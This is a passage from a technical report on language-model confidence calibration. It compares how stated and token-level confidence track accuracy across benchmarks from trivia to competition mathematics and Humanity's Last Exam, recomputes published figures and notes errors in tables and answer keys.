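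Questions from the logic section of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, also allow a comparison between models, because the same 86 questions were easy for some and hard for others. Four models got at least 95% right and had a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and had a mean confidence of 78%. Average accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups and confidence by only 16, a ratio of 0.27. This ratio is about half the LifeEval figure, but it isn't a clean estimate of β because the models differ in more than accuracy.

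### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, varied difficulty by level of education. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set written by people who hold or are working towards a PhD.

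When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with its answer, its accuracy in physics fell from 72.0% on high-school questions to 43.3% on expert questions, while its calibration error rose from 20.6 to 43.4 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence fell by about 6 points, from 93% to 87%, while its accuracy fell by 29 points. Education level was an imperfect guide to difficulty, since GPT-4o got 95.7% of the college biology questions right, so Xu and colleagues also compared confidence with accuracy directly. They found that all three models were less sensitive to difficulty than the people in an earlier psychology experiment.

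Their remedy is answer-free confidence estimation. The model reads ten questions and, without answering them, estimates how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. It gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. The table compares the calibration error of the two methods, in percentage points, on the expert sets (averaged over the three subjects) and on college biology, where accuracy was between 87% and 96%.

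| Model | Expert sets, confidence given with answer | Expert sets, answer-free | College biology, confidence given with answer | College biology, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 16.8 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.1 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The method cut the error on expert questions by more than half for every model. But it made Llama 3 and Claude 3 much worse on college biology, so at least part of their improvement seems to come from lower confidence on all questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easy tasks. They describe these two models' confidence as relatively flat across difficulty levels, and found that GPT-4o's confidence changed clearly more with difficulty.

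They also report that the method cut GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58%, but their table appears to swap the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3. GPT-4o's nine individual results average 23.2 points before and 13.2 after, a cut of 43%.

In a small test on open-ended questions, GPT-4o was more confident in its answers to the harder set. It answered 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries, and 100 from SimpleQA, a set of short but hard factual questions. The confidence it gave with its answers averaged 77% on Natural Questions, where 74% of answers were right, and 87% on SimpleQA, where 31% were right. Confidence given without an answer fell from 75% to 25%, which left GPT-4o 11 points underconfident on SimpleQA instead of 56 points overconfident.

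Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, though they say the mechanism is unclear. Because the method gives one estimate for ten questions, it can show the team with the 90% threshold that a batch is hard, but not which of the ten answers need review.

The same study found that models stated higher confidence when asked to play an expert and lower confidence when asked to play a layperson, while their accuracy hardly changed. Stated confidence thus responds to cues in the prompt even when those cues are unrelated to the chance of being right.

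### How easy benchmarks hide high confidence

A model that states 95% confidence on every answer has a calibration error of 1 point on a benchmark where it answers 96% of questions correctly, and 55 points on one where it answers 40% correctly.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that they answered almost perfectly, and on MMLU, a broad set of academic and professional questions. They were poorly calibrated on GPQA, on SimpleQA, and on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning. On these three, their stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers.

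Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. If a model is overconfident throughout, the correlation is −1 whenever its confidence is a linear function of accuracy with a slope β below 1. This includes constant confidence, where the error is a fixed number minus accuracy. The correlations therefore show that calibration worsened steadily as accuracy fell, but not how fast, and each is calculated from only five benchmarks.

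Mei and colleagues also varied how long o3-mini and Claude reasoned. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, it barely helped accuracy and made calibration worse. They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the mean confidence. Mean confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest to the highest effort.

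Reasoning models still did well on LifeEval, probably because a model can work out the chance of hitting a 1-year window by reasoning about lifespans. When a question depends on a fact the model never learned, reasoning cannot supply it, and further reasoning may only produce more arguments for the wrong answer.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, asked it to find flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer. This reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its stated confidences that fell between 90% and 95%.

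### Models that are calibrated or underconfident

The clearest exception to general overconfidence is o3. These are its results on the six question sets used by Michael and colleagues:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 52.1% | 53.8% | +1.7 points |
| LifeEval | 54.3% | 54.1% | −0.1 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 86.1% | 82.6% | −3.5 points |
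| LSAT logic questions | 96.5% | 81.5% | −15.0 points |
| SAT English | 97.7% | 75.6% | −22.1 points |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 98.1% | 82.7% | −15.4 points |

A team using o3 on these sets would mostly waste reviewers' time on correct answers, which is much less harmful than letting wrong ones through. But the gap rises as accuracy falls. A straight line through the six results has a slope of about 0.6, close to the LifeEval average for all models. By that line, o3 would be overconfident wherever its accuracy was below about 58%. Six results from six different tasks are too few to make that prediction reliable, but they show that a model can avoid overconfidence on a set of benchmarks and still lower its confidence too little as questions get harder.

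Models were often underconfident on easy questions. On SciQ, ten of the eleven were less confident than they were accurate. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated of the four models in Mei and colleagues' study, and it remained fairly well calibrated on their harder benchmarks. But it was one of the seven models that did badly on the LSAT questions, where it got 41.9% right with a mean confidence of 80.9%, so its good calibration evidently depends on the task.

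*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on SimpleQA, the easier FaVIQ, and TriviaQA, the easiest of the three. When models answered in their own words, all nine had their largest calibration error on SimpleQA and their smallest on TriviaQA. GPT-4o's accuracy on the three sets was 35%, 56% and 90%, and its calibration error was 0.450, 0.315 and 0.071. The abstract nonetheless states that large models can suffer "increased miscalibration on easier queries", which appears to contradict this pattern.

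The finding in the abstract comes from a second format, in which models chose between the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. On TriviaQA, adding these options raised GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.071 to 0.083 and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.025 to 0.048. Both increases are small, and both formats used the same easy questions.

With options, however, GPT-4o was worst calibrated on the easiest set, TriviaQA, where its error was 0.083, compared with 0.037 on SimpleQA and 0.036 on FaVIQ. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence on easy questions, but overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of the TriviaQA error, because GPT-4o got 95.55% of the questions right and confidence can't exceed 100%. The other 0.038 or more must be underconfidence, so the result fits the usual pattern of underconfidence on easy questions more than it contradicts it.

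### Newer models

Most of these models are old. Xu and colleagues studied three models from the first half of 2024, and Mei and colleagues studied four from December 2024 to February 2025. The newest models in the LifeEval study and in Chhikara's are from 2025.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all from late 2025. The 38 tasks were split into a standard subset and a hard subset that includes questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, its ability, the effort the task required and four other qualities from 1 to 10.

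To compare ratings with accuracy, the researchers converted them to estimates of success. On standard tasks, larger models had smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy. On hard tasks, confidence remained far from accuracy even in large models. Effort ratings, converted so that high effort indicated likely failure, came closer to accuracy and were sometimes too pessimistic. But an effort rating of 7 out of 10 does not naturally correspond to a probability, so the gap between effort and accuracy depends partly on the conversion.

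The ratings can be compared on how well they rank errors without any conversion. On the hard subset, the best single rating beat confidence by 6.7 points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8.9 points for open ones. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results inflates these margins. Still, effort was most often the best rating, particularly on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on tasks that mainly require recall.

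Bhattacharyya and colleagues also let models decline to answer hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32.2%, rising to 35.2% if it first considered its confidence and 39.4% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved under any instruction, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%, although its ratings before answering helped predict its errors.

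*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar pattern when models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks were barely related to their success. Adding a misleading detail to a problem hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

Small models are the extreme case. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, so their β is close to zero. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and the worst failures came where accuracy was low. Gemma-3-4B got 15.7% of answers right. Its calibration error was 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for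 token-level confidence.

A model's behaviour may contain information about a problem's difficulty even when its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of about 1,000 competition mathematics problems in seven ways that kept its meaning, such as reordering the premises or translating it into Chinese. They measured how often a model's seven answers disagreed, and defined difficulty as the share of other models that got the problem wrong. Disagreement correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, while the average uncertainty of the model's token probabilities correlated with it at only 0.24 to 0.26.

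Even among problems that a model had solved, its answers to rewritten versions disagreed more when the problem was harder. Qwen3-8B, for example, correctly answered a problem that three quarters of the models got wrong. On the seven rewritten versions, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. A team could use such disagreement to flag hard questions, but it would need to generate seven extra answers for each question.

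## Confidence in mathematics

A model that solves a word problem step by step has usually reached its answer before it states the answer. Ma and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B works out how many more cups of sugar than salt a cake still needs. The model writes that the recipe calls for 8 cups of sugar and 7 of salt, calculates "8 - 7 = 1", and gives 1 as its final answer. That last token copies a number from the line above, so its probability should be close to 100%. If the model had mistakenly subtracted the 5 cups of flour, the final 3 would have been almost as probable. The probability of the answer tokens therefore mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the working, and is a poor measure of whether the working is right.

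In longer reasoning, models settle on an answer well before they finish. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's interim answer first matched its final one. The probabilities of the answer tokens still give some information about whether the answer is right. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that models spread their probability over fewer alternatives when the answer was right than when it was wrong, although step-by-step reasoning reduced the spread overall.

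Token probabilities can be much better calibrated when the model answers without reasoning first. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, and required it to choose one of ten options immediately. It got 23% right, with a token-level expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.085. When Ma and colleagues let the same model reason through a set of hard arithmetic problems, it got 26% right, but the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.725. The questions differed as well as the format, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Gemma-3-4B's token probabilities were badly calibrated on MMLU-Pro even without reasoning, so reasoning is not the only source of overconfidence.

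### Five models on easier and harder arithmetic

Ma and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, which repeats the GSM8K problems with larger numbers. Each cell below gives the GSM8K result first, then the GSM-Hard result. The three columns on the right show ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole sequence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
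| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% → 35% | 0.166 → 0.622 | 0.117 → 0.320 | 0.097 → 0.333 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% → 26% | 0.218 → 0.725 | 0.092 → 0.597 | 0.055 → 0.251 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65% → 32% | 0.304 → 0.637 | 0.219 → 0.556 | 0.315 → 0.634 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% → 70% | 0.062 → 0.298 | 0.028 → 0.256 | 0.062 → 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% → 81% | 0.042 → 0.190 | 0.018 → 0.128 | 0.035 → 0.183 |

The ECE in the answer-token column is close to the share of wrong answers in every row. Qwen3-8B got 4.2% of GSM8K wrong with an ECE of 0.042, and 19% of GSM-Hard wrong with an ECE of 0.190, so its answer tokens must have had a probability of about 100% on both sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures imply that mean confidence was about 99% on GSM8K and 97% on GSM-Hard, while accuracy fell by 47 points. The slope of confidence against accuracy, β, is therefore about 0.04. A 90% threshold on answer-token probability would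 pass nearly every answer on both sets.

Whole-sequence scores can reflect mistakes in the reasoning. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of token probabilities over Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K solutions. The curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped at first, because many solutions open with the same phrases, but later diverged.

Whole-sequence scores had a lower ECE than answer tokens for every model on both sets, but this doesn't mean that they respond much to difficulty. The table uses the geometric mean for the whole sequence. With a plain average, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 0.053 on GSM8K and 0.457 on GSM-Hard. If all of the error on GSM-Hard was overconfidence, the average score fell by at most 7 points, from no more than 88% on GSM8K to 81% on GSM-Hard. Much of the score's advantage over answer tokens on GSM-Hard therefore comes from being lower on all questions.

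The exception is P(True) for Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged at least 72% on GSM8K and at most 51% on GSM-Hard. For DeepSeek-R1-8B and the two Qwen models, P(True) was hardly better than the answer tokens. When Ma and colleagues appended the true-or-false question to the original solution instead of starting a new prompt, the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.097 to 0.030 on GSM8K but worsened from 0.333 to 0.465 on GSM-Hard.

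Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE on GSM-Hard for all five models, between 0.028 and 0.188. This method keeps the solution fixed, reruns the model with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens vary. But Ma and colleagues chose how much of the network to switch off separately for each model and question set, using 100 marked examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off 10% on GSM8K and 20% on GSM-Hard. On the tuning examples, the 20% setting gave an ECE of 0.141 on GSM-Hard and 0.576 on GSM8K. The method therefore did well partly because they had tuned it to the difficulty of each question set.

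### What the fitted parameters show

If only the base rate changes, the Platt scaling slope should be the same on both sets, and the intercept should fall by the same amount as the log-odds of accuracy. Ma and colleagues give the slopes and intercepts for P(True) but do not make this comparison. The last column below is calculated from their accuracies.

| Model | Slope | Intercept | Change in intercept | Change in log-odds of accuracy |
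|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.48 → −1.74 | −2.22 | −2.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 → 0.79 | 1.07 → −1.36 | −2.43 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.18 → 0.11 | 1.70 → −0.18 | −1.88 | −1.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.054 → 0.065 | 0.46 → −1.29 | −1.75 | −1.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 → 0.52 | 1.54 → −1.38 | −2.92 | −1.68 |

Llama-3.1-8B matches the prediction almost perfectly and belongs in the row of the earlier diagnostic table where only the base rate changes. Llama-3.2-3B comes close, although its slope rose somewhat. If wrong answers had become harder to tell from right ones, both models' slopes should have fallen.

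Qwen3-4B's intercept matches the prediction, but its slope fell by about 40%, so it doesn't fit the simple account. The match may also be a coincidence, because the intercept describes answers with a P(True) of 50% and this model gives nearly all its answers a P(True) close to 100%. Qwen3-8B's answers are also concentrated near 100%, and its intercept misses the prediction by more than one unit of log-odds. At a P(True) of 99.99%, however, its fitted log-odds fall by 1.72, very near the predicted 1.68. When a model gives so few answers a moderate P(True), the fitted line gives little information about moderate confidence.

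DeepSeek-R1-8B's slopes are nearly zero, so its P(True) barely separated right answers from wrong ones even on the easier set. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right, because the model was trained to put final answers in a box, while the grading program looked for them after a marker. Ma and colleagues think this mismatch is the main reason for the model's low accuracy.

They do not report AUROC, which would directly measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but their Brier scores allow a rough check. The part of the Brier score that recalibration cannot remove is at most the Brier score minus the squared ECE. This part equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and zero if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

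For Llama-3.1-8B's whole-sequence score on GSM-Hard, the Brier score was 0.299 and the ECE 0.320. This leaves at most 0.299 − 0.102 = 0.197, compared with 0.228 for a useless score at 35% accuracy. The score accounts for at least 14% of the variation between right and wrong answers. The same calculation for its other scores gives these minimums:

| Llama-3.1-8B score | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
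| Answer tokens | 4% | 4% |
| P(True) | 8% | 9% |
| Whole sequence | 14% | 14% |

The true percentages could be higher, and could differ more between the two sets, but there is no evidence here that ranking got worse. The low figure for answer tokens also explains why recalibrating them helps little. Platt scaling fitted on GSM-Hard itself cut their ECE from 0.622 to 0.091, but the resulting Brier score of 0.219 was only slightly better than the score from stating 35% for every answer.

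### Wrong answer keys in GSM-Hard

Some of the overconfidence on GSM-Hard comes from errors in its answer key. *PAL* (2022) created the set by replacing a number in each GSM8K problem with a larger one, making the same change in a program that had solved the original, and running the program to get the new answer. *PAL* checked 25 programs by hand, found no errors, and worked out the last 50 answers manually. The paper's example changes $23 to $15687 in the question but to 15678 in the program. This may be a misprint, but the same slip in the dataset would make an answer wrong.

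*An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024) reviewed the first 50 GSM-Hard answers that one model had apparently got wrong and found that the answer key was wrong for 25 of them. Other answers in the key are absurd, such as a negative number or a fraction of a person. *MARIO* (2024) also found worked solutions that still had the original numbers, and advised researchers not to use GSM-Hard until someone fixes it. GSM8K has far fewer errors. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K problems.

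The model in the 2024 review scored 54.8%. If half of its recorded errors were errors in the key, about 23% of the key's answers would be wrong. Qwen3-8B matched the key on 81% of the questions, so at most 19% of the key's answers can be wrong, unless the model repeated some of the key's mistakes. The two figures are compatible because the first is based on only 50 answers.

If anywhere near 19% of the GSM-Hard answer keys are wrong, Qwen3-8B made hardly any real errors on the benchmark, and most of its apparent overconfidence is an artefact of those keys. The result for Llama-3.1-8B would change much less. If 19% of the keys are wrong and the model did as well on those questions as on the others, its true accuracy would be 43% instead of 35%, and the ECE of its answer tokens would be about 0.54 instead of 0.62.

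The answer format may also have caused marking errors on GSM-Hard. The GSM8K prompt that Ma and colleagues reproduce includes an instruction to write the answer as an integer. If they used the same instruction for GSM-Hard, a model that followed it would be marked wrong wherever the answer key gives a decimal.

### Carrying a correction from one set to the other

The team with the 90% threshold could recalibrate using its marked answers to easy questions before moving to hard ones. Ma and colleagues tested this approach with the answer-token scores of two models. They fitted isotonic regression and temperature scaling on one set of questions and applied them unchanged to the other. The table gives the ECE on the test set. For the last column, they fitted isotonic regression on questions from the same source as the test set.

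| Model | Fitted on → tested on | No correction | Isotonic | Temperature | Isotonic, fitted on the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K → GSM-Hard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K → GSM-Hard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard → GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM-Hard → GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |

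Corrections fitted on GSM8K, the easier set, always reduced calibration error on the harder set, but not nearly enough. The best one removed a third of Llama-3.1-8B's error, leaving an ECE of 0.413. These corrections could adjust for saturated tokens but not for the fall in accuracy, as expected after a change in base rate. Three of the four corrections fitted on the harder set increased the error on GSM8K because they lowered confidence much too far. The fourth, temperature scaling on Qwen3-4B, helped slightly.

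Matching the difficulty sometimes mattered more than matching the model. An isotonic map fitted to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM-Hard cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on that set to 0.095, compared with 0.413 using Llama's own map for GSM8K. But a correction from another model could also fail at the same difficulty. Temperature scaling fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the same set from 0.166 to 0.824. That figure equals Llama's accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero for every answer. Qwen's more saturated token probabilities needed a temperature of 3.9, about twice Llama's. Applied across a whole vocabulary, a temperature that high can leave little probability for the chosen token.

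Recalibration needs fewer marked examples when the questions are hard. A small random sample from GSM8K contains mostly right answers, so it provides little evidence of how often high-confidence answers are wrong. A sample of the same size from GSM-Hard contains many confident errors, so fifty marked answers to hard questions may be more useful for recalibration than thousands of answers to easy ones.

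### Competition problems

GSM-Hard makes only the arithmetic harder, whereas competition problems are hard because of the reasoning. Unlike open conjectures, competition problems also have known answers to mark against. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026; a different Ma from the one cited elsewhere in this report) tested Qwen3-8B without its extended reasoning mode on MATH-500, a set of mixed mathematics problems, and on two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. It measured token-level and stated confidence in separate runs, so each measure has its own accuracy figure.

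| Question set | Token-level: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Stated: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 0.075 | 0.743 | 82.8% | 0.115 | 0.566 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 0.204 | 0.832 | 61.8% | 0.370 | 0.567 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 0.329 | 0.759 | 43.3% | 0.492 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 0.461 | 0.750 | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.674 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 0.486 | 0.796 | 18.3% | 0.665 | 0.612 |

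Token-level and stated confidence both became steadily less calibrated as accuracy fell, and stated confidence was worse calibrated on every set. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, mean token-level confidence fell from 92% on MATH-500 to 69% on AIME 2025, while stated confidence fell only from 94% to 85%. On that assumption, β is roughly 0.36 for token-level confidence and 0.15 for stated confidence. The published formula for token-level confidence is a plain product of probabilities, which would be almost zero for a long solution, so the researchers presumably adjusted it for length.

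AUROC was about as high on AIME as on the easier MATH-500, both for token-level confidence, which ranked answers fairly well, and for stated confidence, which ranked them poorly. This again suggests that the calibration curve shifted rather than that ranking got worse. The evidence is thin, because each AIME set has only 30 problems. Because the model attempted the same problems repeatedly, AUROC also partly measures whether it can tell problems it can solve from ones it can't, which is easier than telling right attempts from wrong ones at a single problem.

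*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model's stated confidence after it had reasoned at length. Mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, and the last column is calculated from this limit.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 0.034 | 98% |
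| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 0.133 | 98% |
| OlympiadBench | 61.4% | 0.333 | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 48.2% | 0.425 | 91% |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% | 0.477 | 95% |
| AIME 2026 | 42.5% | 0.481 | 91% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 0.528 | 88% |

Between MATH-500 and AIME 2025, accuracy fell by almost 50 points and confidence by about 10, which gives a β of 0.2. Qwen3-8B came out in 2025, so its training cannot have included the AIME 2026 problems. Its accuracy and calibration error on those problems were between its results for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so memorised problems probably don't distort the older results much.

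The model got about 48% right on both AIME 2024 and MinervaMath, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, with similar calibration errors of 0.425 and 0.477. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better on AIME 2024, where its AUROC was 0.82, than on MinervaMath, where it was 0.61. After recalibration, a team could use the model's confidence to decide which AIME 2024 answers to review, but it would be much less useful for MinervaMath.

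Stated confidence changes little because models use few values. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer each question in a large set of training problems ten times. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and high values were as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

### Training that rewards only correct answers

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that this causes overconfidence, because the model does best by putting all of its probability on one correct solution and gains nothing by remaining uncertain. They also argue that the model then concentrates its probability on a single solution to new problems, where that solution may be wrong.

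Their measurements only partly support this. They report that average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. But in their main results, token-level accuracy after training was 42.5% and ECE was 0.370, so mean confidence can't have been above 0.80. Calibration as measured by ECE improved from 0.461 to 0.370, because accuracy rose by 15 points. The claim that calibration got worse relies on a variant of ECE that counts only overconfident bins. That variant should never exceed ordinary ECE, but it does in several of their results.

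The decline in ranking is a better reason for concern. The trained model made fewer errors, but its confidence was less useful for identifying them. Averaged over the five sets, training lowered the AUROC of token-level confidence from 0.796 to 0.749 and that of stated confidence from 0.609 to 0.532, which is barely better than guessing.

### Proofs and newer models

All the competition results above come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The evidence on larger and newer models comes from related tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence. For almost all of them, calibration was worst among answers given with high or very high confidence, which are the answers that skip review when only low-confidence answers are checked. The two exceptions were very likely to be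 right when they gave near-maximum confidence.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence both before and after solving a problem. Both models remained clearly miscalibrated on mathematics and logic, but were better calibrated on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Confidence given after solving was often more accurate. On logic problems, however, working through the solution made Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence less accurate, raising its ECE from 0.341 to 0.472 and lowering its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695. Stated confidence can thus have the same problem as answer tokens, in that a chain of reasoning makes its conclusion look more certain than it is.

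## Expert-level exams and open research problems

Humanity's Last Exam tests overconfidence across expert subjects, not only mathematics. Its questions range from category theory to hummingbird tendons, and about a quarter are multiple choice. The tested model states its confidence along with its answer, and another model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the key, ignoring harmless differences such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

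The scoring code sorts a model's answers by confidence, groups them about 100 at a time, and computes the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error over the groups. With groups this small, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 5 points if it gave every answer 50% confidence, because the number of heads in 100 coin tosses typically differs from 50 by about 5. As with ECE, a model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its RMS error.

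### From 3% to 55% accuracy

When the exam came out in January 2025, accuracy was below 10% and calibration error was mostly above 80%. The first seven rows below come from the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. The other rows come from the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain, as of 24 November 2026. The last column shows the ceiling just described.

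| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
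| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second place on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First place on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 points is close to the maximum of 100, so its confidence must have been far too high in nearly every group of answers. It answered one question in 37 correctly on the exam. That accuracy and the calibration error together imply that its mean confidence was between 75% and 92%.

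Between GPT-4o and the current leader, calibration error fell by 50 points and accuracy rose by 52. Calibration error would have fallen by a similar amount if confidence had stayed the same and models had only learned to answer more questions correctly. A falling calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence that models have become better at recognising what they don't know.

Some models clearly lowered their confidence. GPT-5's average confidence was at most 75%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's could have been as high as 94% at similar accuracy. The lowest upper limit on the leaderboard is 54%, for a model with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported that those two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. That fits o3's results on the easier tests described earlier,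 where it was calibrated or underconfident.

### Equal accuracy, different calibration

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-place model have nearly the same accuracy, at 46.44% and 46.50%, but their calibration errors are 51 and 20. A low base rate can explain why a model's calibration error is larger on hard questions than on easy ones, but not the 31-point difference between these two models, which answered the same questions with the same base rate.

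The team with the 90% review threshold would get very different results from the two models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stated 97% on every question, its calibration error would be 51, the published value. Every answer would then pass without review, and more than half would be wrong. The other model's mean confidence is at most 67%, so no more than about three quarters of its answers can have a confidence of 90% or higher. How many of those are wrong depends on how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which neither accuracy nor calibration error measures.

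Models with similar accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam can differ widely in calibration error. On the exam's text questions, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 40.4% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, with calibration errors of 56 and 40. After the researchers corrected faulty questions and answers, the calibration errors were 49 and 32, so the gap between the models remained.

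### Questions that earlier models failed

Short-answer questions reached human review only if every model in the initial check had failed them. Multiple-choice questions went forward only if the models did no better on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

This check makes the models that took part look more overconfident than they are, as in the earlier example where a model's own errors were labelled "hard". If a model states 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, only the 300 it got wrong pass the check. Real models' answers vary between attempts, which is one reason their accuracy on the exam was low but not zero.

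Now take a second model with the same calibration that had no part in the check. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the first model's, it gets 70% of the 300 surviving questions right and shows no gap. If it also fails half of the 300 and gets 70% of the rest right, its accuracy is 35%. In general, if the second model's confidence is $a$ and it is sure to fail a share $s$ of the surviving questions, then

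$$\text{added gap} = s \times a$$

Some of the shared failures occur because the questions are hard, as expert exam questions are supposed to be. Others come from misconceptions that models learn from similar training data, and users would see fewer of these failures on questions that weren't selected this way.

The effect is strongest for GPT-4o and other frontier models of 2024. It should fade for later models, especially those from developers whose models took no part, and as accuracy rises. The current leader answers 54.8% of the questions correctly, so it can share at most about 45% of the earlier models' failures.

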